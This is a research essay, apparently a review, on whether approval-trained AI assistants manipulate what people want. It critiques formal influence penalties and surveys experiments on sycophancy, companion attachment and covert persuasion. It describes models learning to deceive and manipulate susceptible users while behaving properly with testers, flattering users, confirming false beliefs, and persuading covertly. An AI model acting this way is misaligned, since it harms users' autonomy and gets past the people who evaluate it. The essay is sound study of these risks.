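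Because the total, Σ Δ_θ(t), counts the distance from the baseline every week, any lasting change eventually uses up any fixed budget B. The first five weeks use 0.2 + 0.4 + 0.6 + 0.8 + 1 = 3 points. Keeping Alice's concern 1 point below the baseline then uses another point every week, so if B is 20, the assistant must stop after 22 weeks and let her recover. This helps Alice, but the same limit would apply if the assistant had introduced her to swimming and she had come to love it.

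*Constructive Alignment* presents δ_max as a limit on the speed of change, but Δ_θ(t) measures how far the person is from where she would otherwise have been at time t. To limit speed, the formula would have to compare one week's distance with the next week's. Δ_θ(t) can also miss large changes, because it compares averages. For example, a video feed might turn a man with no strong political views into an extremist. On a scale from −10 to 10, he starts at 0 and is equally likely to end up at −10 or 10. His average position is still 0, so the formula gives zero influence. Carroll and colleagues' definition would count this as influence, because it compares the probabilities of every way he might develop.

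The size of a change is also a poor guide to its importance. Suppose we represent a woman's preferences as a list of numbers between 0 and 1, and measure change by Euclidean distance. If her love for her husband falls from 1 to 0, the distance is 1. If her liking for ten vegetables rises by 0.5 each, the distance is √(10 × 0.25), or about 1.6. We could give her love for her husband a larger weight, but that would rely on a judgement about what matters to her.

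Most importantly, the bound limits how much an AI changes people but not how, so it allows a small deception and rules out an honest conversation that transforms someone's life. The paper lets developers choose a different baseline when doing nothing seems like the wrong one. An AI tutor, for example, could be compared with a human tutor. For Alice, we might choose a conscientious dietician, and then the soothing would count as a departure from the baseline but encouragement would not. But we would be choosing the dietician because we already think encouragement is the right sort of influence.

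### What if the AI had done nothing?

Max Harms, who works on AI systems that let people correct them, faced the same difficulty in *Formal Faux Corrigibility* (2024). Harms didn't know how to define the difference between counsel and manipulation, and suggested as a stopgap that developers penalise both. The AI would lose points for any difference between a person's values and what those values would be if the AI did nothing. Harms called this a bad choice because it discourages changes that people would welcome on reflection, including those that come from talking about the history of philosophy.

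Byrnes thinks Harms understates the problem with penalizing changes in what people want, because plain facts also cause such changes. A man who learns that grapefruit interferes with his medicine will stop wanting grapefruit. An AI that avoided all such changes could hardly tell anyone anything, though Byrnes has since allowed that this may be an overstatement. One possible reply is that the man still ultimately wants to stay well, so a penalty only on changes in ultimate values would leave the AI free to warn him. This reply works for the grapefruit case, but less well for a woman who watches an accurate film about pig farming and finds that she now cares about pigs. She may have always cared about suffering and learned where some of it happens, or the film may have given her a new value. The penalty will be hard to apply because it depends on which of these happened.

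Penalising only unusually large effects on the world wouldn't help either. Some researchers hope such a penalty would discourage manipulation, since changing what a person wants can affect everything she does afterwards. But as Byrnes points out, good advice can have effects just as large.

Like the constrained objective, Harms's penalty would discourage an AI from protecting people. If an advertiser would have manipulated Alice in the AI's absence, then blocking the advertiser makes her values differ from the baseline. Harms accepts this problem and suggests a narrower comparison, between what Alice values now and what she would value if the AI had frozen for a moment. The AI could then build her a defence against advertisers when she asked for one, since her values at that moment would be much the same with or without the freeze. But gradual soothing also changes very little from one moment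 to the next, so an AI that may ignore tiny differences can still soothe her slowly. If it must instead add them all up, a year of talking about philosophy again incurs a large penalty.

### Asking the selves that might have been

A commenter on Byrnes's essay describes another approach, from the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that works on AI safety. As the commenter understands it, an AI considering an action would ask all the future selves that a person could become through the AI's possible actions, not just the one that this action would produce. It would tell each of them honestly what the action leads to, and go ahead only if they approved on the whole.

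The example is an advertisement so persuasive that anyone who sees it devotes their life to making paperclips, and is delighted to do so. But most of a person's possible future selves never see it, and they reject it when they learn that it leads to a world full of paperclips, so the AI doesn't show it. Alice is similarly protected if nobody has soothed her in most of her possible futures. Her preferences can still change in many ways, because the AI consults future Alices who have had new experiences and learned from them.

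The difficulty is deciding how to count possible futures. If an assistant has a thousand ways to soothe Alice and ten ways to leave her worries alone, and we count them all equally, nearly all of her future selves are soothed, so the proposal permits the soothing. We could count the thousand ways as one, but we would need a reason that didn't assume the soothing was wrong. The commenter acknowledges that the proposal needs a sensible way to weight actions and combine the selves' opinions, and suspects that it would fail for extremely intelligent systems if only future humans did the judging.

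### Judging how the change happened

Most of these objectives compare where a person ends up with a starting point, a baseline or another possible self. In *The Problem of Legitimate Value Change* (2024), Nora Ammann focuses on the process of change. People's values are malleable and can change in good or bad ways, so an AI that can change them should avoid doing so illegitimately. Ammann draws on Callard's idea of aspiration. Roughly, a change is more legitimate the more the person takes an active part in directing it, and less legitimate the more it weakens her ability to do so.

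This criterion seems closer to what people mean by manipulation than any measure of how far preferences move. It allows a student to change beyond recognition over ten years of music lessons, but rules out even a small change made without her noticing. By this criterion, soothing Alice is wrong whether or not she ends up happy, because the assistant took over a change she had been directing in herself.

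How far a person directed her own change is harder to turn into an objective. A DR-MDP's reward functions can't score a change in the person, and even an extended version would need a number for how far she directed it. Developers might count how often the AI explained itself, or how often she paused to think and then agreed. But an AI trained on such a measure may learn to get her to agree without thinking much, as websites get visitors to accept cookies. The devoted parents who never set out to change would also score badly on these measures.

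The commenter on Byrnes's essay who distinguished legitimate from illegitimate ways of changing one's mind suggests a way to avoid defining the difference. People often have a slow way of changing their minds that they trust, such as reading, arguing with friends and sleeping on it. Developers could train an AI to predict where this process would lead and to get there faster. The AI would learn from how people's opinions shift over time, ignoring shifts caused by processes those people don't trust, such as taking heroin. Byrnes replies that he doesn't know a good way to give such an abstract aim to the brain-like systems he studies, and doesn't say whether it would work for language models.

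The suggestion would serve Alice well if a year of talking to her doctor and friends would either leave her still caring about her health or persuade her to worry less for reasons she could defend. But someone has to specify which slow process she trusts, and Alice should do so before the assistant starts work, because if it asks her afterwards, she may well choose the assistant itself.

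## Do today's AI systems change what people want while pleasing them?

Alice is imaginary, but hundreds of millions of people now take advice from AI systems trained partly on human approval. To find a real case like hers, researchers would have to show that someone liked how a system influenced her, that the influence changed what she wanted, and that she would have objected if told about the change beforehand. Several experiments show that people like it when an AI flatters or befriends them, and a few show that this shifts what they want, usually by a small amount. The researchers in these experiments never asked participants beforehand whether they would object to the shift.

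### Early warnings

Williams and Carroll (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained language models to get good feedback from simulated users. The models reliably learned to manipulate and deceive users when this earned approval. Even when only 2 percent of the simulated users were susceptible, the models learned to recognise those users and manipulate them, while behaving properly with everyone else. Someone who tested such a model on 20 random users would have about a two in three chance of meeting no susceptible user and missing the problem. Extra safety training, or a second model that filtered out bad answers, helped in some settings, but in others the models learned subtler manipulation.

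The researchers chose in advance how susceptible the simulated users were, so the experiment shows what this kind of training can teach a model, but not how many real people would be susceptible.

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, and withdrew it within days because it flattered users so much. The company later explained that it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which had probably weakened the signals that limited flattery. People who tried the update before its release seemed to like it, though some expert testers found its behaviour slightly off. The incident is good evidence that training on user approval can reward flattery outside a simulation, but it doesn't show whether a few days of flattery changed what anyone wanted.

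### Hearing that one is right

Flattery wasn't limited to that update. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, tested 11 models, including GPT-4o, on requests for personal advice. The models endorsed what the user had done or planned to do 48 percent more often than people did. In a set of Reddit posts about quarrels where other Reddit users had judged the poster to be in the wrong, the models sided with the poster in 51 percent of cases.

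Cheng and colleagues then tested how such answers affect people in three experiments with 2,405 Americans. In the most realistic one, 800 participants each recalled a real quarrel and discussed it for eight rounds with a model that either endorsed their behaviour or disapproved of it. Those whose behaviour it endorsed rated themselves about 1 point more in the right on a seven-point scale, and about half a point less willing to repair the relationship. They also rated the quality of the answers 9 percent higher and their own likelihood of coming back 13 percent higher.

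This experiment measured liking directly, but it may not have found a change in what anyone wanted. A man who concludes that a quarrel was his friend's fault has less reason to apologise, but he may care about the friend as much as before. If so, his case resembles the version of Alice's in which the assistant falsely tells her that fast food is harmless. The experiments also had no neutral condition, so some of the difference may come from the disapproving model making people more contrite.

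Participants often described the flattering models as "objective" or "fair", which hints that some would have objected to the flattery. People who ask for an outside opinion and get their own back have grounds for complaint, even if they enjoyed the conversation. But Cheng and colleagues didn't ask participants whether they would still have liked the answers had they known the model was there to agree with them.

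Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, followed people for longer and measured something closer to a preference. For three weeks, 1,364 Americans either discussed personal matters every other day with a flattering, neutral or challenging AI, or used no AI. People usually preferred to take personal problems to friends and family, but this preference was weaker among those who used the flattering AI than among those who used the neutral one. The difference was 0.37 points on a seven-point scale, a small effect (d = 0.19, or about a fifth of a standard deviation). Those who used the flattering AI were also slightly less satisfied with their interactions with other people (5.51 compared with 5.70), though they spent no less time with them.

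In a separate experiment, 500 people tried all three kinds of AI without labels and chose one to continue with; 54.6 percent chose the flattering one. They tended to say it understood them best and was easiest to talk to, while those who chose the challenging one were more likely to mention objective advice.

Ibrahim and colleagues also came nearer than most to asking people what they wanted beforehand. They asked 228 people how much they would value various kinds of support from an AI or from someone close to them. People valued understanding and care much more from a person (d = 0.77), and validation too (d = 0.64), but they valued practical information about equally from both. These weren't the people who later used the flattering AI, and someone who doesn't much value validation from an AI may not mind getting it, so the survey doesn't show that people want information from an AI and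 are then won over by its flattery. They might mind the validation much more if they were told they would come to rely on it.

How researchers ask also affects which answers people say they prefer. *LLMs as Oracles* (2026) reports an experiment in which users asked for their immediate preference, the only kind a thumbs-up button records, favoured a model's original answers over those of a retrained version. When asked to take self-discovery into account, users chose the retrained version more often, though not significantly more than half the time.

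### Wanting a companion more and liking it less

The best evidence that AI can change what people want comes from experiments on AI designed to form a relationship with its user. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) adjusted the internal activity of one language model to make five versions, ranging from cold and formal to very warm. They randomly assigned 2,028 British adults to one version each and had them talk to it for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. In a second trial, another 1,506 people had a single conversation and answered questions a month later.

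After the first conversation, people rated the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 100-point scale, but by the twentieth the gap had shrunk to 4 points. Over the same month, people who used the warm versions became more attached. They felt sadder when conversations ended, by 6 points on average, and this sadness grew faster than it did among users of the cold versions. By the end they were also 5.8 points more inclined to seek AI companionship in future, after adjusting for their initial inclination. A single conversation had no detectable effect of this kind.

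Kirk and colleagues describe this as a gap between wanting and liking, which psychologists also find in addiction. They classified 23 percent of the participants as wanting the AI more while liking it less. Some people's ratings will drift in opposite directions by chance, so comparing groups is more informative than that figure alone. About one more person showed the pattern for every 23 who used a warm version instead of a cold one, or for every 11 who also talked about personal matters instead of politics.

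The gap shouldn't be exaggerated, because on average people still found the warm versions slightly more engaging at the end. A behavioural measure was also less clear. At the end of the month, 44 percent of participants chose to spend extra time saying goodbye to the AI, but users of the warm versions did so no more often overall than users of the cold ones.

When people want a companion more but enjoy it less, they are less like Alice, who stays content, and closer to Parfit's addict, who wants his next injection but gets no pleasure from it. We can object to that on ordinary grounds, especially as Kirk and colleagues found that a month with a warm version did not improve people's emotional or social health.

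The researchers knew how much each participant wanted AI companionship before the month began. They could have come close to testing the full case by also asking then whether the participant would mind wanting it more by the end of the month.

These effects may matter more as models get warmer. Kirk and colleagues scored 100 models released between 2023 and 2025 and found that relationship-seeking behaviour rose by about 1 point a year on a ten-point scale. In their experiment, the moderately warm version produced the most attachment. The typical 2025 model was more than halfway from the unaltered model to that version.

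### A temporary change of values

An AI may also shift people's priorities when nobody has designed it to please or persuade them. In *Deflecting the Value Compass*, Rahman, Sadek and Desai (2026) had 200 Americans each write advice on three real dilemmas faced by strangers, such as whether to take a better job in another city when a partner would rather stay. Before writing about the second dilemma, 150 of them discussed it for up to ten minutes with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini. The researchers had told the models to help people think without recommending anything or promoting any values. The other 50 participants instead read a fixed passage of AI-written considerations.

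After each dilemma, participants rated from 1 to 6 how much they resembled people with various values. Rahman and colleagues subtracted the average for social values, such as caring for others and respecting tradition, from the average for personal ones, such as success and independence. Compared with the readers, people moved towards personal values by 0.43 points after talking to ChatGPT, 0.38 after talking to Claude and 0.31 after talking to Gemini (d = 0.37 to 0.51). These are moderate effects for a short conversation in which the model took no side.

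The experiment found no evidence that the changes lasted. After the third dilemma, which everyone worked through without AI, the differences from the readers ranged from −0.06 to 0.08, and none was statistically significant. The whole session typically took under half an hour. With only 50 people in each group, the experiment could have missed a small lasting change.

A likely explanation is that the conversation brought ambition to mind without making people more ambitious. That could still matter to someone who accepts a job before the effect wears off.

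Participants liked all three models and their values shifted, but how much they liked the models didn't significantly predict how far their values moved. The people who only read the passage also rated the AI favourably. Participants learned at the end that the researchers had been measuring their values, and that would have been a good time to ask whether they minded.

### Ratings and regret in real conversations

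Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) studied ordinary use rather than experiments with volunteers. In *Who's in Charge?*, they used a privacy-preserving tool to classify 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025, looking for those that could lead users to hold false beliefs, make value judgements that weren't really their own, or act against their values. They called this *disempowerment potential* because a transcript rarely shows what the user went on to think or do.

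Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, a severe risk of false beliefs, appeared in 0.076 percent of conversations, or about one in 1,300. At 100 million conversations a day, that rate would mean 76,000 such conversations daily. About 8 percent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle showed at least a moderate risk of some kind, compared with under 1 percent of those about software.

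Sharma and colleagues then looked at more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated. For each kind of risk, conversations where it was moderate or severe got a thumbs-up more often than average. This fits what the experiments found about flattery, though we don't know how the same users would have rated a more careful answer.

Some transcripts showed that harm had occurred. In about one conversation in 2,100, a user had apparently adopted a false belief, such as a conspiracy theory that Claude had confirmed. Most kept believing it, and these conversations got more approval than average. In about one in 5,500, a user had acted against their own values, often by sending a partner or relative a message that Claude had drafted. Many regretted it at once, saying things like "it wasn't me" and "I should have listened to my own intuition", and these conversations got much less approval than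 average.

So users seem to approve of being misled and disapprove of acting out of character. But the method partly produces this contrast, because Sharma and colleagues counted expressions of regret as one sign that someone had acted against their values. Regret also comes after the act. Someone who is sorry about a message she sent this morning may well have agreed to the plan beforehand, and in any case she isn't content now.

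In the 1.5 million conversations, the researchers found no one whose value judgements had actually become less their own. They warn that this isn't evidence that it doesn't happen, because their method examined one conversation at a time and relied on users to say that something had gone wrong. The soothed Alice would never say so, and someone who read only one of her cheerful conversations about burgers wouldn't know that she used to worry about her health.

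The same researchers tested whether training would encourage disempowering answers. They wrote 360 prompts that invited Claude to take over a user's judgement, generated 32 answers to each, and selected the highest-scoring ones using a preference model, which scores answers for use in training. The share of disempowering answers did not change much. That is better than the raw ratings would suggest, but it also means that selecting by score did little to reduce such answers.

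### Eight weeks of covert argument

If an AI could easily change what people want without their noticing, a chatbot that spent two months trying should have a large effect. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested this on 3,160 American voters. The participants first spent a month getting used to a custom-built chatbot. For the next eight weeks, some had a version that argued against their view of universal basic income whenever the subject came up naturally. Others had an ordinary version, and some of these had a single, openly persuasive conversation about basic income at the end.

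Eight weeks of covert argument moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, and the one open conversation moved it by 0.36. If the question had been on a ballot, these would be shifts of about 1 and 21 percentage points. The margin of error for the 1-point shift includes zero.

The effect was small partly because the chatbot seldom had a chance to argue. It mentioned basic income in only about 3.4 percent of conversations, and 40 percent of the people who had this version never saw a mention, even after the researchers added features to encourage economic topics. The mentions were also short, with a median of 54 words compared with 212 in the open conversation. But adjusting for the people who never saw the argument raises the estimated effect only to 0.068.

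Participants who had the covert version were also slightly more likely to say that the chatbot was biased and trying to persuade them, and slightly less willing to keep using it. A company that tried covert persuasion could therefore lose customers, which is some protection against deliberate propaganda.

It protects less against what happened to Alice. Her assistant didn't need to wait for an opening, because she brought up food and health herself. It also told her what she wanted to hear, whereas the voters' chatbot contradicted them. Velez and colleagues found that people whose habits gave the chatbot more openings were no more persuaded, which counts against the idea that influence simply builds up. But even the third of users with the most predicted openings averaged fewer than two persuasive conversations each, so we can't tell what effect a hundred would have had.

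Manipulative tactics may not be what makes an AI persuasive, according to Google DeepMind's evaluation. Akbulut and colleagues ran nine studies with 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. Gemini 3 Pro argued for one side of a question about public policy, investments or food supplements. The researchers told it to use manipulative tactics in one condition, and gave it the same goal without telling it to manipulate in another. A comparison group read cards that also favoured one side.

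In the policy discussions, the model used tactics such as appeals to fear or guilt in 30.3 percent of its replies when told to use them, and in 8.8 percent when not. Yet people's beliefs and choices often changed about as much in both conditions. Compared with the cards, the model did best on investments and worst on supplements. When it wasn't told to manipulate people about supplements, it was less likely than the cards to strengthen the belief it was arguing for. Results also differed between countries, especially between India and the other two.

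Appeals to fear and guilt were associated with less change in belief. Perhaps people resent them, or the model used them when someone was already resisting. Either way, developers could not reliably predict how much people change by counting manipulative tactics, or learn much about the tactics by measuring the change.

### Why a changed opinion isn't a changed preference

The table sets out what each group of researchers found that people liked, and what changed.

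| | Did people like it? | What changed | When measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheng and colleagues | Yes | View of a quarrel, willingness to make up | Straight afterwards |
| Ibrahim and colleagues | Yes | Where to take personal problems | Over three weeks |
| Kirk and colleagues | Yes, but less over time | Wish for AI companionship | Before and after four weeks |
| Rahman and colleagues | Yes, as did the control group | Balance of personal and social values | Straight afterwards, and gone by the next task |
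| Sharma and colleagues | Yes, unless they had acted against their values | Some users' beliefs and actions | Within one conversation |
| Velez and colleagues | Slightly less than an ordinary chatbot | Opinion on one policy, very slightly | During and after eight weeks |
| Akbulut and colleagues | Less for supplements than for other topics | Beliefs and choices | Straight afterwards |

Much of what changed is opinion. A voter who drops his opposition to basic income after seeing evidence that most people would keep working still ultimately wants the same things, like the man who gives up grapefruit because of his medicine. A 21-point shift could come about entirely in this way, and if the evidence was sound, it would involve no manipulation.

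Timing is another problem, because people who have just heard one side of an argument will have its points in mind when they answer the next question, as with the values that moved for a few minutes. Some changes last longer. In a side experiment by Velez and colleagues, a chatbot that praised social media moved people's attitudes by 0.17 standard deviations, and 0.10 remained three weeks later. But three weeks is short compared with the change in Alice, whose worries never came back.

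What people say can also differ from what they would choose. Someone may keep telling researchers that her friends matter more to her than any machine while she calls them less and less. A survey of her opinions would find no change. The size of AI's effect on opinions, whether small or large, is therefore weak evidence about whether it is changing people's preferences.

### Asking people before, during and after

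A study of the full case would begin by asking people about changes that haven't happened to them. Researchers could describe a life in which the participant would rather talk to an AI than to a friend about a bad day, is happy with this, and wouldn't want to change back. They would ask how much she would like or dislike becoming that person, and whether her answer would depend on how the change came about. They should avoid the word "manipulation" and mix in changes that people would probably welcome, such as coming to enjoy exercise. Thinking about these questions might put people on their guard, so the researchers should ask only a random half of the participants.

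The researchers would then randomly assign people to an assistant trained to satisfy them, a more neutral assistant, or none. Every few weeks for perhaps a year, they would ask how much people liked the assistant and test what they believed about the relevant facts. They would also offer real choices, such as an hour with the assistant or a free dinner with a friend. Comparing these choices with people's beliefs would help distinguish those who want something new from those who have been misinformed.

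At the end, the researchers would correct any false beliefs, explain what the assistant had done, and show each person her original answer if she had given one. They would then ask whether she was glad of the change. Several months after she had stopped using the assistant, they would ask again and have her make the same choices again. A person like Alice would have said no at the start, changed anyway, kept the change after learning the truth, and been glad of it.

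Even without any AI, some people would come to welcome changes they once dreaded. Suppose this happens to 5 percent of the original objectors who have no assistant and 8 percent of those who have the satisfying one. The assistant would then be responsible for the change in about 3 of every 100 objectors. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting that difference, researchers would need about 1,050 objectors in each group. If 60 percent of people object, researchers would have to ask about 1,750 people per group at the start. That would be a large study, but not much larger than some that researchers have already run.

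The ethical problem is harder to solve. The researchers would be trying to change people in ways those people had just said they didn't want. If they asked for full consent, those who objected most would presumably refuse to take part, and they are the people the study is about. The researchers could instead recruit people who were about to start using a companion app anyway, and pay a random half of them to wait six months. They would then add no influence of their own, but they wouldn't control what the app did. If users came to prefer the app to their friends, it would be hard to tell whether it had soothed them into that preference or they had simply enjoyed using it.
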